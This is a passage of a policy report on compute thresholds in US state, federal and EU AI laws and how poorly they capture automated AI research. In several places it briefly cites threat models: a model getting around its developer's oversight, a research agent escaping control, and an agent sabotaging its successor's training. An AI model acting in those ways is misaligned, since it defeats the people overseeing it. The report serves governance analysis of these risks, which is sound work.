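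Crossing the compute threshold triggers only some of the bill's duties. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis, a developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. A developer must explain whether and how it assesses a risk, but can choose the method.

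The statute covers internal use only in part. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers owe a transparency report only when they release a model outside the company. But large developers must address internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and send the state summaries of their assessments. These internal-use rules are the part of the law most relevant to automated research, and they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

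The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required $100 million of compute as well as 10^26 operations, and it had a separate rule for distilled models that cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law largely follows California's definitions, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and its main duties reserved for large developers. It is stricter about reporting incidents. CSIS gives the deadline as 72 hours, while California's deadlines depend on how severe the incident is.

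Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules. The overview doesn't give a compute threshold. An auditor would presumably have to decide whether a developer had counted its models correctly, so the counting rules would matter more in Illinois than in California.

### The bills in Congress

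None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, to take part. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. This is a much heavier burden than California places on the same models. The energy secretary could propose another definition,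 but only Congress could approve it.

The next bill began as the Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue could count as frontier developers under the draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

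In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan turned the frontier AI part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the compute threshold is 10^26 operations. The bill drops the revenue requirement for the lowest tier of developers, so the transparency and incident-reporting duties start the day a developer crosses the compute threshold. The higher tiers add conditions on revenue and spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the change to the lowest tier because, under the June draft, a rich laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations.

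In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". This phrase is unusually helpful for regulating automated research because "used" can cover a model that a company only runs internally. The drafters probably included it to establish Congress's power to legislate, since the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states. Large developers would also need a procedure for deciding whether to use a model internally and whether to deploy it. The definitions don't mention AI research.

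Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision would keep stricter state laws in force, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kinds. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Obernolte isn't a formal sponsor of the revision.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

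Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare MONITOR and SAFE with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations for verification. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal deployment. It would also give the regulator powers over automated research. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

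Their comparison covers the powers in the bills but gives no compute threshold for any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces SAFE's outline, refers to "frontier" AI and also gives no figure. So it remains unclear whether these proposals use a compute threshold, or whether Trahan's revision keeps the July bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. This matters a great deal for SAFE because a power to limit automated research would be much narrower if it applied only to developers with models above 10^26 operations.

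The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, measures compute in dollars. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. With the chip and rental price assumed above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, close to the usual threshold. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, so it wouldn't have covered the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

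### Why 10^26 spread

The October 2023 executive order didn't explain how it arrived at 10^26 operations, but the figure suited an order meant to give the government notice of coming models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was five times that, so it would apply to the next generation of models and probably to nothing already on sale. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was below the GPT-4 estimate, which suits a law meant to cover the leading models of the day.

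Later drafters seem to have copied the executive order's wording as well as its number. The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also appears in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. S. 5616, a Senate bill in the U.S. Congress of 2023 and 2024, defines a covered data centre by a maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations, written out in full, which matches the order's threshold for computing clusters. Two groups of drafters would be unlikely to choose the same wording and number independently.

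Legislators have sensible reasons to borrow an existing threshold. A company that has already counted its compute for California can use the same figure in New York, and a legislator who keeps the familiar number avoids reopening the argument about where to set it. The RAISE Act's amendments show how strong these incentives are. California's choices also influence other jurisdictions because it acted first, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. None of this is evidence that 10^26 is the right number, and six texts that copy one another provide no more support for it than the first one did.

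Justifications that concern AI research are even harder to find. The executive order's stated concern was that large models could help people make weapons, could carry out powerful cyberattacks and could evade human control. California's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar list, and the FRONTIER Act follows it closely. These lists would cover a research agent that escaped its developer's control, but not one that worked obediently and made AI progress ten times faster.

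The AI Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both mention AI that could train or improve AI, but neither bases its compute threshold on that ability. A recital of the AI Act lists models "training other models" among the possible systemic risks, alongside models that copy themselves, but the recitals defend compute as an approximation of a model's general capabilities. The bill defines artificial superintelligence partly by a capacity to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could get around human control. It uses this definition for a purpose other than deciding which systems to evaluate.

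A drafter who wanted to justify a threshold by reference to AI research would need some evidence of how much training compute it takes to produce a useful research agent. The executive order's lower threshold for biology shows that drafters can set a separate threshold for a particular danger, but none has yet published one for AI research.

Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations that Newsom sent to the legislature before its return on 7 December 2026. They would let the state cap the computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. The cap would cover the compute that research agents use while they work, most of which existing thresholds leave out. The proposal isn't law, and it would need new counting rules, because a company would have to separate the chips running its research agents from those serving its customers.

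## How a fixed threshold ages, and how it can be updated

A fixed compute threshold becomes both over-inclusive and under-inclusive as it ages. Developers keep training larger models, so a threshold set above one year's leading models covers ordinary models a few years later. Developers also keep finding better methods, so models below the threshold come to have abilities that once took 10^26 operations.

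An earlier fixed threshold, in US export controls of the 1990s, defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, advances in commercial computers soon made the definition obsolete. The Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete too, and for several years the controls did little or nothing useful.

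### More models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of each year to 2028. Kumar and Manning start with all the compute that developers will use for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This figure averages a historical growth rate of 6.3 and another forecaster's 3.4, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.

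They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The forecast also depends on the largest run's share of the total. If that share is half, at most two runs of that size can fit, but if it is a twentieth, twenty can. Nobody knows this share in advance, so Kumar and Manning ran 1,000 simulations with shares mostly between 5% and 50%. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

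| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gets a similar result with a different method. It projects the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then distributes the sizes of other models below it. Its median is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Depending on investment, the 2027 figure could be anywhere from 10 to 80. The two forecasts aren't independent, though, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

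The counts so far fit the forecast fairly well. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, whose latest entries date from about mid-2025, has 33 models, plus 22 others that might belong on it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, so 33 is about right for mid-2025. Only two models on the list are above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

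Even this "actual" count consists largely of estimates. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI often inferred a model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed at 1.6 × 10^25 could easily be below the EU's threshold. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell within their 90% ranges. This was to be expected, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

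A regulator's count would differ from both forecasts. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, but a law might treat them as two. Some models above the threshold will never be on sale in Europe. Neither forecast includes models that companies keep secret, which may do the most AI research.

### The same ability takes less compute

Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result vary widely, partly because they measure different things. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability first reached with 10^26 operations can be reached with 10^25 after log 10 / log *r* years.

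| Yearly reduction | What it measures | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Compute needed to predict text equally well | 2.1 years |
| About 6 times | Compute needed for the same general ability, judged by benchmarks | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | Compute a later developer needs to match an existing model | 10 months |
| 60 times | The same, at the top of the estimated range | 7 months |

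The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the study's exact value of 2.8, at which a given amount of compute becomes twice as effective about every eight months. The figure of 6 comes from Epoch AI and has a wide uncertainty range.

The highest estimates, from 16 to 60, are for catch-up progress. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a later developer knows that the ability is possible, can copy published methods and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Legislators need to know how soon a company below the threshold could have an ability that once required a model above it, and catch-up progress is the closest measure of this. But these estimates are sensitive to which models researchers compare, and a small model can match a large one on a benchmark without matching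 it at much else. None of the estimates measures research ability in particular, and the compute required for it could fall faster or more slowly than the compute required for general ability.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, another developer could match Grok 4 with less than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after 18 months. At sixfold a year it would take 11 months, and at sixteenfold 7 months. After that, the threshold would no longer guarantee that the law covers a model as capable as Grok 4.

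Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that models with small training budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They use a scaling law in which loss depends on training compute *C*:

loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The second term is error that more compute cannot remove. By this formula, raising compute from 10^24 to 10^25 lowers the loss from about 1.90 to 1.84, and raising it to 10^26 lowers the loss only to 1.80. Better methods and cheaper chips help everyone, so the advantage of a bigger budget first grows and then shrinks. If that is right, a compute threshold will eventually separate models that differ very little.

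But it would be a mistake to rely on this for research agents. The scaling law assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could teach models different skills. In their data, models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best, but the evidence on models that are cheap to train is inconclusive, and that gap may even be growing.

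### Up or down

Regulators can raise a threshold to deal with the growing number of models or lower it to deal with improving methods, but a single number can't do both. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 operations in 2026. To keep covering only the leading models, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have grown about fivefold a year. It would reach 2.5 × 10^27 by 2028. To cover any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2026, the threshold has to fall by a factor of three each year, to 1.1 × 10^25 by 2028. The first threshold would then be more than 200 times the second.

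California's SB 1047 used a version of each in turn. The text that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If training efficiency tripled each year, this test would have covered models trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by 2026. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced the test with the $100 million cost requirement.

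That cost requirement would have made the bill cover less over time. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, so the same run would cost $100 million after one year. After that, the bill would stop covering models at the compute threshold. After five years, a model could use almost 4 × 10^26 operations and still cost too little to be covered.

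### A threshold that follows the largest run

A statute can avoid a fixed number by covering every model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Under the version that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rule covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges spanning 6 to 35. A cutoff of about a third would cover 6 to 8 models a year, and a cutoff of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

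Another method is to rank models by training compute. In its database, Epoch AI calls a model a frontier model if it ranked in the top five when it was released. A law that used this rule could put heavy duties on the fifth-largest model and none on a sixth of almost the same size.

A stable count helps a regulator with a limited staff, but a relative threshold makes planning difficult for developers. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a company plans to start a run of 1.6 × 10^26 in nine months. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold will by then be about 1.7 × 10^26 and the rule won't cover the company's model. If it grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be about 1.4 × 10^26 and the rule will cover it. The company's duties therefore depend on its rivals' training plans, which it doesn't know. A statute could fix whether the rule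 applies on the day the company commits its chips to the run, but the company still wouldn't know the answer before that day.

The regulator also needs to know the size of the largest training run. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the run for Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known. If the size of the largest run had actually grown fivefold in a year, a threshold calculated from public information would be five times too low. A relative threshold therefore needs compulsory reports from the biggest developers to work properly.

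A dangerous ability also stays dangerous after larger models appear. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a model that can run a research programme unsupervised. The law covers the model because the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which is 5 × 10^26. A year later the largest run is 2.5 × 10^27, so the threshold has risen to 2.5 × 10^26. A second company can then train a model with 10^26 operations and better methods, and it would have no duties under the law even though its research agent would be more capable than the first company's.

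This is less of a problem if the law's purpose is to investigate unfamiliar models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares such a law to the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which manufacturers need a licence for any chemical that isn't on a government list of known ones, so the regulated category changes as regulators learn. A relative threshold works similarly if the largest models are the ones with unknown abilities, so it is a reasonable trigger for testing and reporting.

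A threshold set relative to the frontier is a poor choice for limiting a known danger. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. With automated research, both probably matter. The leading companies mostly determine how fast the whole field advances, but an agent can sabotage its successor's training just as well at the tenth-ranked company.

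### Who can change the number

Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold by delegated act. This is a rule that the Act empowers the Commission to adopt without new legislation, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the thresholds, which should "reflect the state of the art". Algorithmic improvements might suggest a lower threshold, but the Act's systemic-risk class is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so reflecting the state of the art would normally mean a higher threshold.

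France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold, in their case to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the legal news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising the threshold.

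The Commission has a quick procedure for updating the threshold but has been slow to use it. In October 2025, the study by Erben and colleagues proposed regular review periods, which Article 51 doesn't require. An internal Commission note then listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

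SB 1047 would have given a similar but narrower power to California's Government Operations Agency. From January 2027, the agency was to set the compute thresholds, and the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. It couldn't have changed the $100 million cost requirement or replaced compute with another measure. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

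The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is even stricter about who decides. Congress would have to approve any new definition from the energy secretary by joint resolution, Biometric Update reports. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, like a bill, so the secretary's proposal would bring in expertise without making the change much easier. The bill's evaluation programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That is a long time for a fixed threshold, since a threefold annual improvement would cut the compute needed for an ability by a factor of 27 in only three years.

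### How much US law lets an agency decide

Federal agency rules are quicker to write than legislation, but still slow. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect and answer public comments, issue a final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. *Legal Considerations* says that reaching a final rule can take several months to several years, and that White House review of major rules typically adds several more months. If a new threshold took 18 months, the largest training runs would grow about elevenfold in that time at Epoch AI's rate. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did with a rule on chip exports to China in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline for a particular rule.

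In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". The Energy Department had defined it to include motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Judges would now decide for themselves which reading was better.

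Congress can avoid most of this problem by telling an agency in plain words to define "frontier model" and keep the definition current. It is harder to decide how much freedom to give the agency. If the statute authorises only new compute figures, the agency may be unable to respond when a method that needs little compute makes compute a bad measure. If the statute authorises almost anything, the agency runs into the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance.

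*Legal Considerations* imagines an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years when a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with very little compute. The agency adds a test of what models can do, and a company sues. Even if the agency had a broad instruction to update the "technical conditions", a sceptical court might decide that Congress had never clearly approved the new test. An agency that tried to replace a compute threshold with a test of research ability could face the same challenge.

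A separate doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate, but it is easier to satisfy. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and it kept the test in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

There is also a good democratic reason for caution, because a tenfold change in the threshold can free most of the covered companies from their duties or bring in many new ones, and companies will lobby whoever has the power to make it. But if only a legislature can change the threshold, it will usually be out of date. The statute could sensibly state whether the threshold should follow the leading models or a fixed level of ability, require a review every year, and let an agency move the number within set limits. It should also say explicitly that the agency may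 replace compute with another measure, and on what grounds.

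## Abilities that training compute does not measure

A compute threshold, even one that an agency updates every month, gives the same legal status to two models trained with the same number of operations, although one could be far better at AI research. Part of the difference comes from training, because some operations improve research ability much more than others. The rest comes after training, when the developer decides how long the model may reason, what software to put around it and how many copies to run.

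### Post-training

Pre-training exposes a language model to a lot of code and many research papers, but gives it no practice at finishing a research task. Developers can provide that practice with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. This method suits much of research engineering because a computer can score the result.

Post-training can improve a model while adding little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models took around a hundred times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train. Developers then found effective ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about ten. In its illustration, $20 million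 of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance from $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the factor varies with the benchmark.

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, and competition left it too little time to do the same with a larger one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

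Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, those models took less than 6 × 10^25, so the American threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the best models of the period.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, so it would soon make up much of the total. Developers would then need bigger training runs to keep improving, and total compute might again become a better guide to general ability, but research skill would still depend on which tasks the developer chose to train on.

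The counting rules in the EU and California include post-training compute but give it no extra weight. An operation used to teach a model to debug training code counts the same as one used to teach it to predict the next word of a recipe.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Regulators would then not have to track routine adaptations, such as the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They derive the figure from a scaling law relating a model's loss to its training compute. The loss in their data varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest clear improvement. With the law's exponent of 0.15, a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the compute, an increase of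 14.4% that they round up to 15%.

But the calculation assumes that the extra compute goes to more of the same training. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training used only 10% as much compute as pre-training. A 15% rule would not count this post-training, although it made the model perform like one with ten times the pre-training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the pre-training compute.

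### Post-training by another company

A company can also post-train a model that somebody else built. In the EU, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under this rule, the company becomes a provider if its fine-tuning uses more than 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at the rental price assumed earlier. If it instead trains the model to do research using 1% of the original compute, at a cost of about $420,000, it has none of a provider's duties under the rule, however good the model becomes at research.

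If a company modifying a model doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original and can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines set the cutoff for the modification's compute at a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds this cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission, but its technical documentation only has to cover the modification.

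The Commission uses a fraction because larger models take more compute to train on the same data. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may reach a third at present. The rule is a reasonable test of whether somebody has in effect trained a new model, but a poor way to tell whether they have turned an ordinary model into a research agent.

California has no equivalent rule. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute the developer has used or intends to use, so the statute probably doesn't cover a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

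### Reuse, expansion and distillation

Developers can save compute by building on earlier models. In model expansion, they add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. Kickstarting resembles distillation, except that the student may surpass its teacher. In reincarnation, developers use agents from earlier reinforcement learning to train a new agent faster. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of the savings:

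| Method | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Expansion | 20% to 76% of the compute |
| Distillation | 60% of the compute, for the best distilled models at equal performance |
| Kickstarting | 9.6 times fewer training steps to match an agent trained from scratch |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

They recommend that when a developer distils, kickstarts or reincarnates a model, the EU and the United States multiply its training compute by up to about ten, to approximate the compute needed to reach the same performance from scratch. The distilled student in the earlier example had a total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Multiplied by ten, that total would be 9.8 × 10^25, nearly ten times the EU's threshold and just under the American one.

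The evidence for a factor of ten is thin. For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos rely partly on how small the student models are, but a model with a tenth of the parameters doesn't necessarily take a tenth of the compute to train. A 60% saving is a factor of only 2.5. The kickstarting result dates from 2018, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure such savings. Because the factor is "up to" ten, a regulator would also have to choose one for each model, which it could hardly do without testing the model's abilities.

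The European Commission's later guidelines settle some of the questions that Pistillo and Villalobos raised. The compute count for an expanded model includes the compute used to train the parameters it started from. The count for a distilled model excludes its teacher's training, and the same is probably true of a kickstarted model, which also learns from a teacher's behaviour. California's clause mentions neither method.

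The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, even if it totaled less than 10^26 operations. At the assumed rental price, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

Even this clause did not settle whether the cost of running the teacher counts toward the cost of training the student. In the earlier example, training the student would cost about $2.5 million, and running the teacher to produce the student's training material would cost another $11 million. The clause would have covered the student only if the second amount counted. It still had an advantage over a tenfold allowance, because a regulator would need to establish which model was the teacher but not how much the student had gained from it.

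The clause doesn't appear to have survived the later amendments, which largely adopted California's definitions.

### Longer reasoning

A trained model can often give a better answer if the developer lets it use more computation, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an example from the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, playing without looking ahead, reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, about the level of a human professional. With the same training compute, it reached 5,185 when it searched through possible moves. That gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version that searches.

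For language models, Ord cites work suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. His rule of thumb works in powers of ten:

effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, because the exponent rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. That is well above the American threshold, although the model's actual training compute is a hundredth of that threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos give a similar exchange rate for mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference usually replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

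Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point, because many methods reach a plateau where more inference adds nothing. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. Gundlach and colleagues add that if inference only multiplies the effect of training compute, it will have the same diminishing returns. Developers keep raising the plateau, though. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

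Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer and when a person would need a long time to find it. Much research engineering fits both conditions. If an agent claims to have made a training program run faster, someone can time it. Checking whether an agent has chosen a good research direction takes longer, so extra inference may help less there.

In the EU, inference compute counts towards a model's total only if the outputs become training data, and the American thresholds don't mention inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would include it. Ord sees a serious difficulty, because current thresholds identify dangerous models, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used the model. The same model could be below the threshold when answering a short question and above it when working on a proof for a week.

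Ord suggests extending the law to models above a lower compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations, if their post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference compute. He concedes that this rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also cover a great many models now that such post-training is common.

### Scaffolds

A scaffold can make up for a model's weaknesses. A model that loses track of a long project can keep notes in a file, and one that makes arithmetic mistakes can run a program instead. A research scaffold might let the model search old experiments, start new ones on a cluster, wait for the results and have another copy of the model review them. Ansari argues that such an agent's ability comes from the scaffold as much as from the model.

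Nobody has a reliable way to convert the gain from a scaffold into an equivalent amount of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention scaffolding as a technique that needs more research but don't estimate its effect. The gain presumably varies between tasks, and it may shrink as developers train models to do the same things without scaffolds.

Building a scaffold takes no training operations, so it adds nothing to the count in any of these laws. Even if a court accepted that a scaffold was one of the "other material modifications" in California's law, there would be no training compute to add.

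Developers can also change a scaffold after the model has passed its tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the example of a developer altering how several copies of a model work together in a product. They note that developers sometimes make such changes before outside assessors can update their risk assessments.

### Many copies in parallel

When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2024 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it.

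A fairly small model can reach similar numbers. The mixture-of-experts model in the earlier counting example has 50 billion active parameters and took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. Generating a token takes about 10^11 operations. If the developer runs the model on the 50,000 chips from the hardware example at 10% of their peak speed, the chips produce 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens per second each. The assumed speed is low because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does.

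Over 90 days, those copies would use about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, more than six times as many as the model's training used. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $8 million and the 90 days of work about $216 million, but the legal count would include only the training.

Copies of a model can divide work between them, for instance by testing a thousand variants of a training method, or they can attempt the same problem separately. If one copy solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent copies solves it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. A correct answer is also only useful if someone can recognise it. Adding copies doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week.

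Longer reasoning leaves less chip capacity for running extra copies. Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the developer can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. Distillation eases this constraint. A student model with 30 billion parameters needs about a thirteenth as much computation per token as a teacher with 400 billion, so the same chips can run about thirteen times as many copies.

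### Why the gap matters more for automated research

For many of the dangers legislators had in mind, the abilities of one copy of a model are a fair guide to the risk. If a model can lead a beginner through making a weapon, a single conversation may be enough to cause a disaster, and the number of chips the developer owns hardly matters.

How much a company gains from AI research agents depends on how many it runs, how long they reason and how many experiments they can start. Suppose two companies have identical models and equal numbers of chips, but one gives its research agents 1% of the chips and the other gives them 60%. The second company is automating research on a far larger scale, but the two models have the same status under any training compute threshold.

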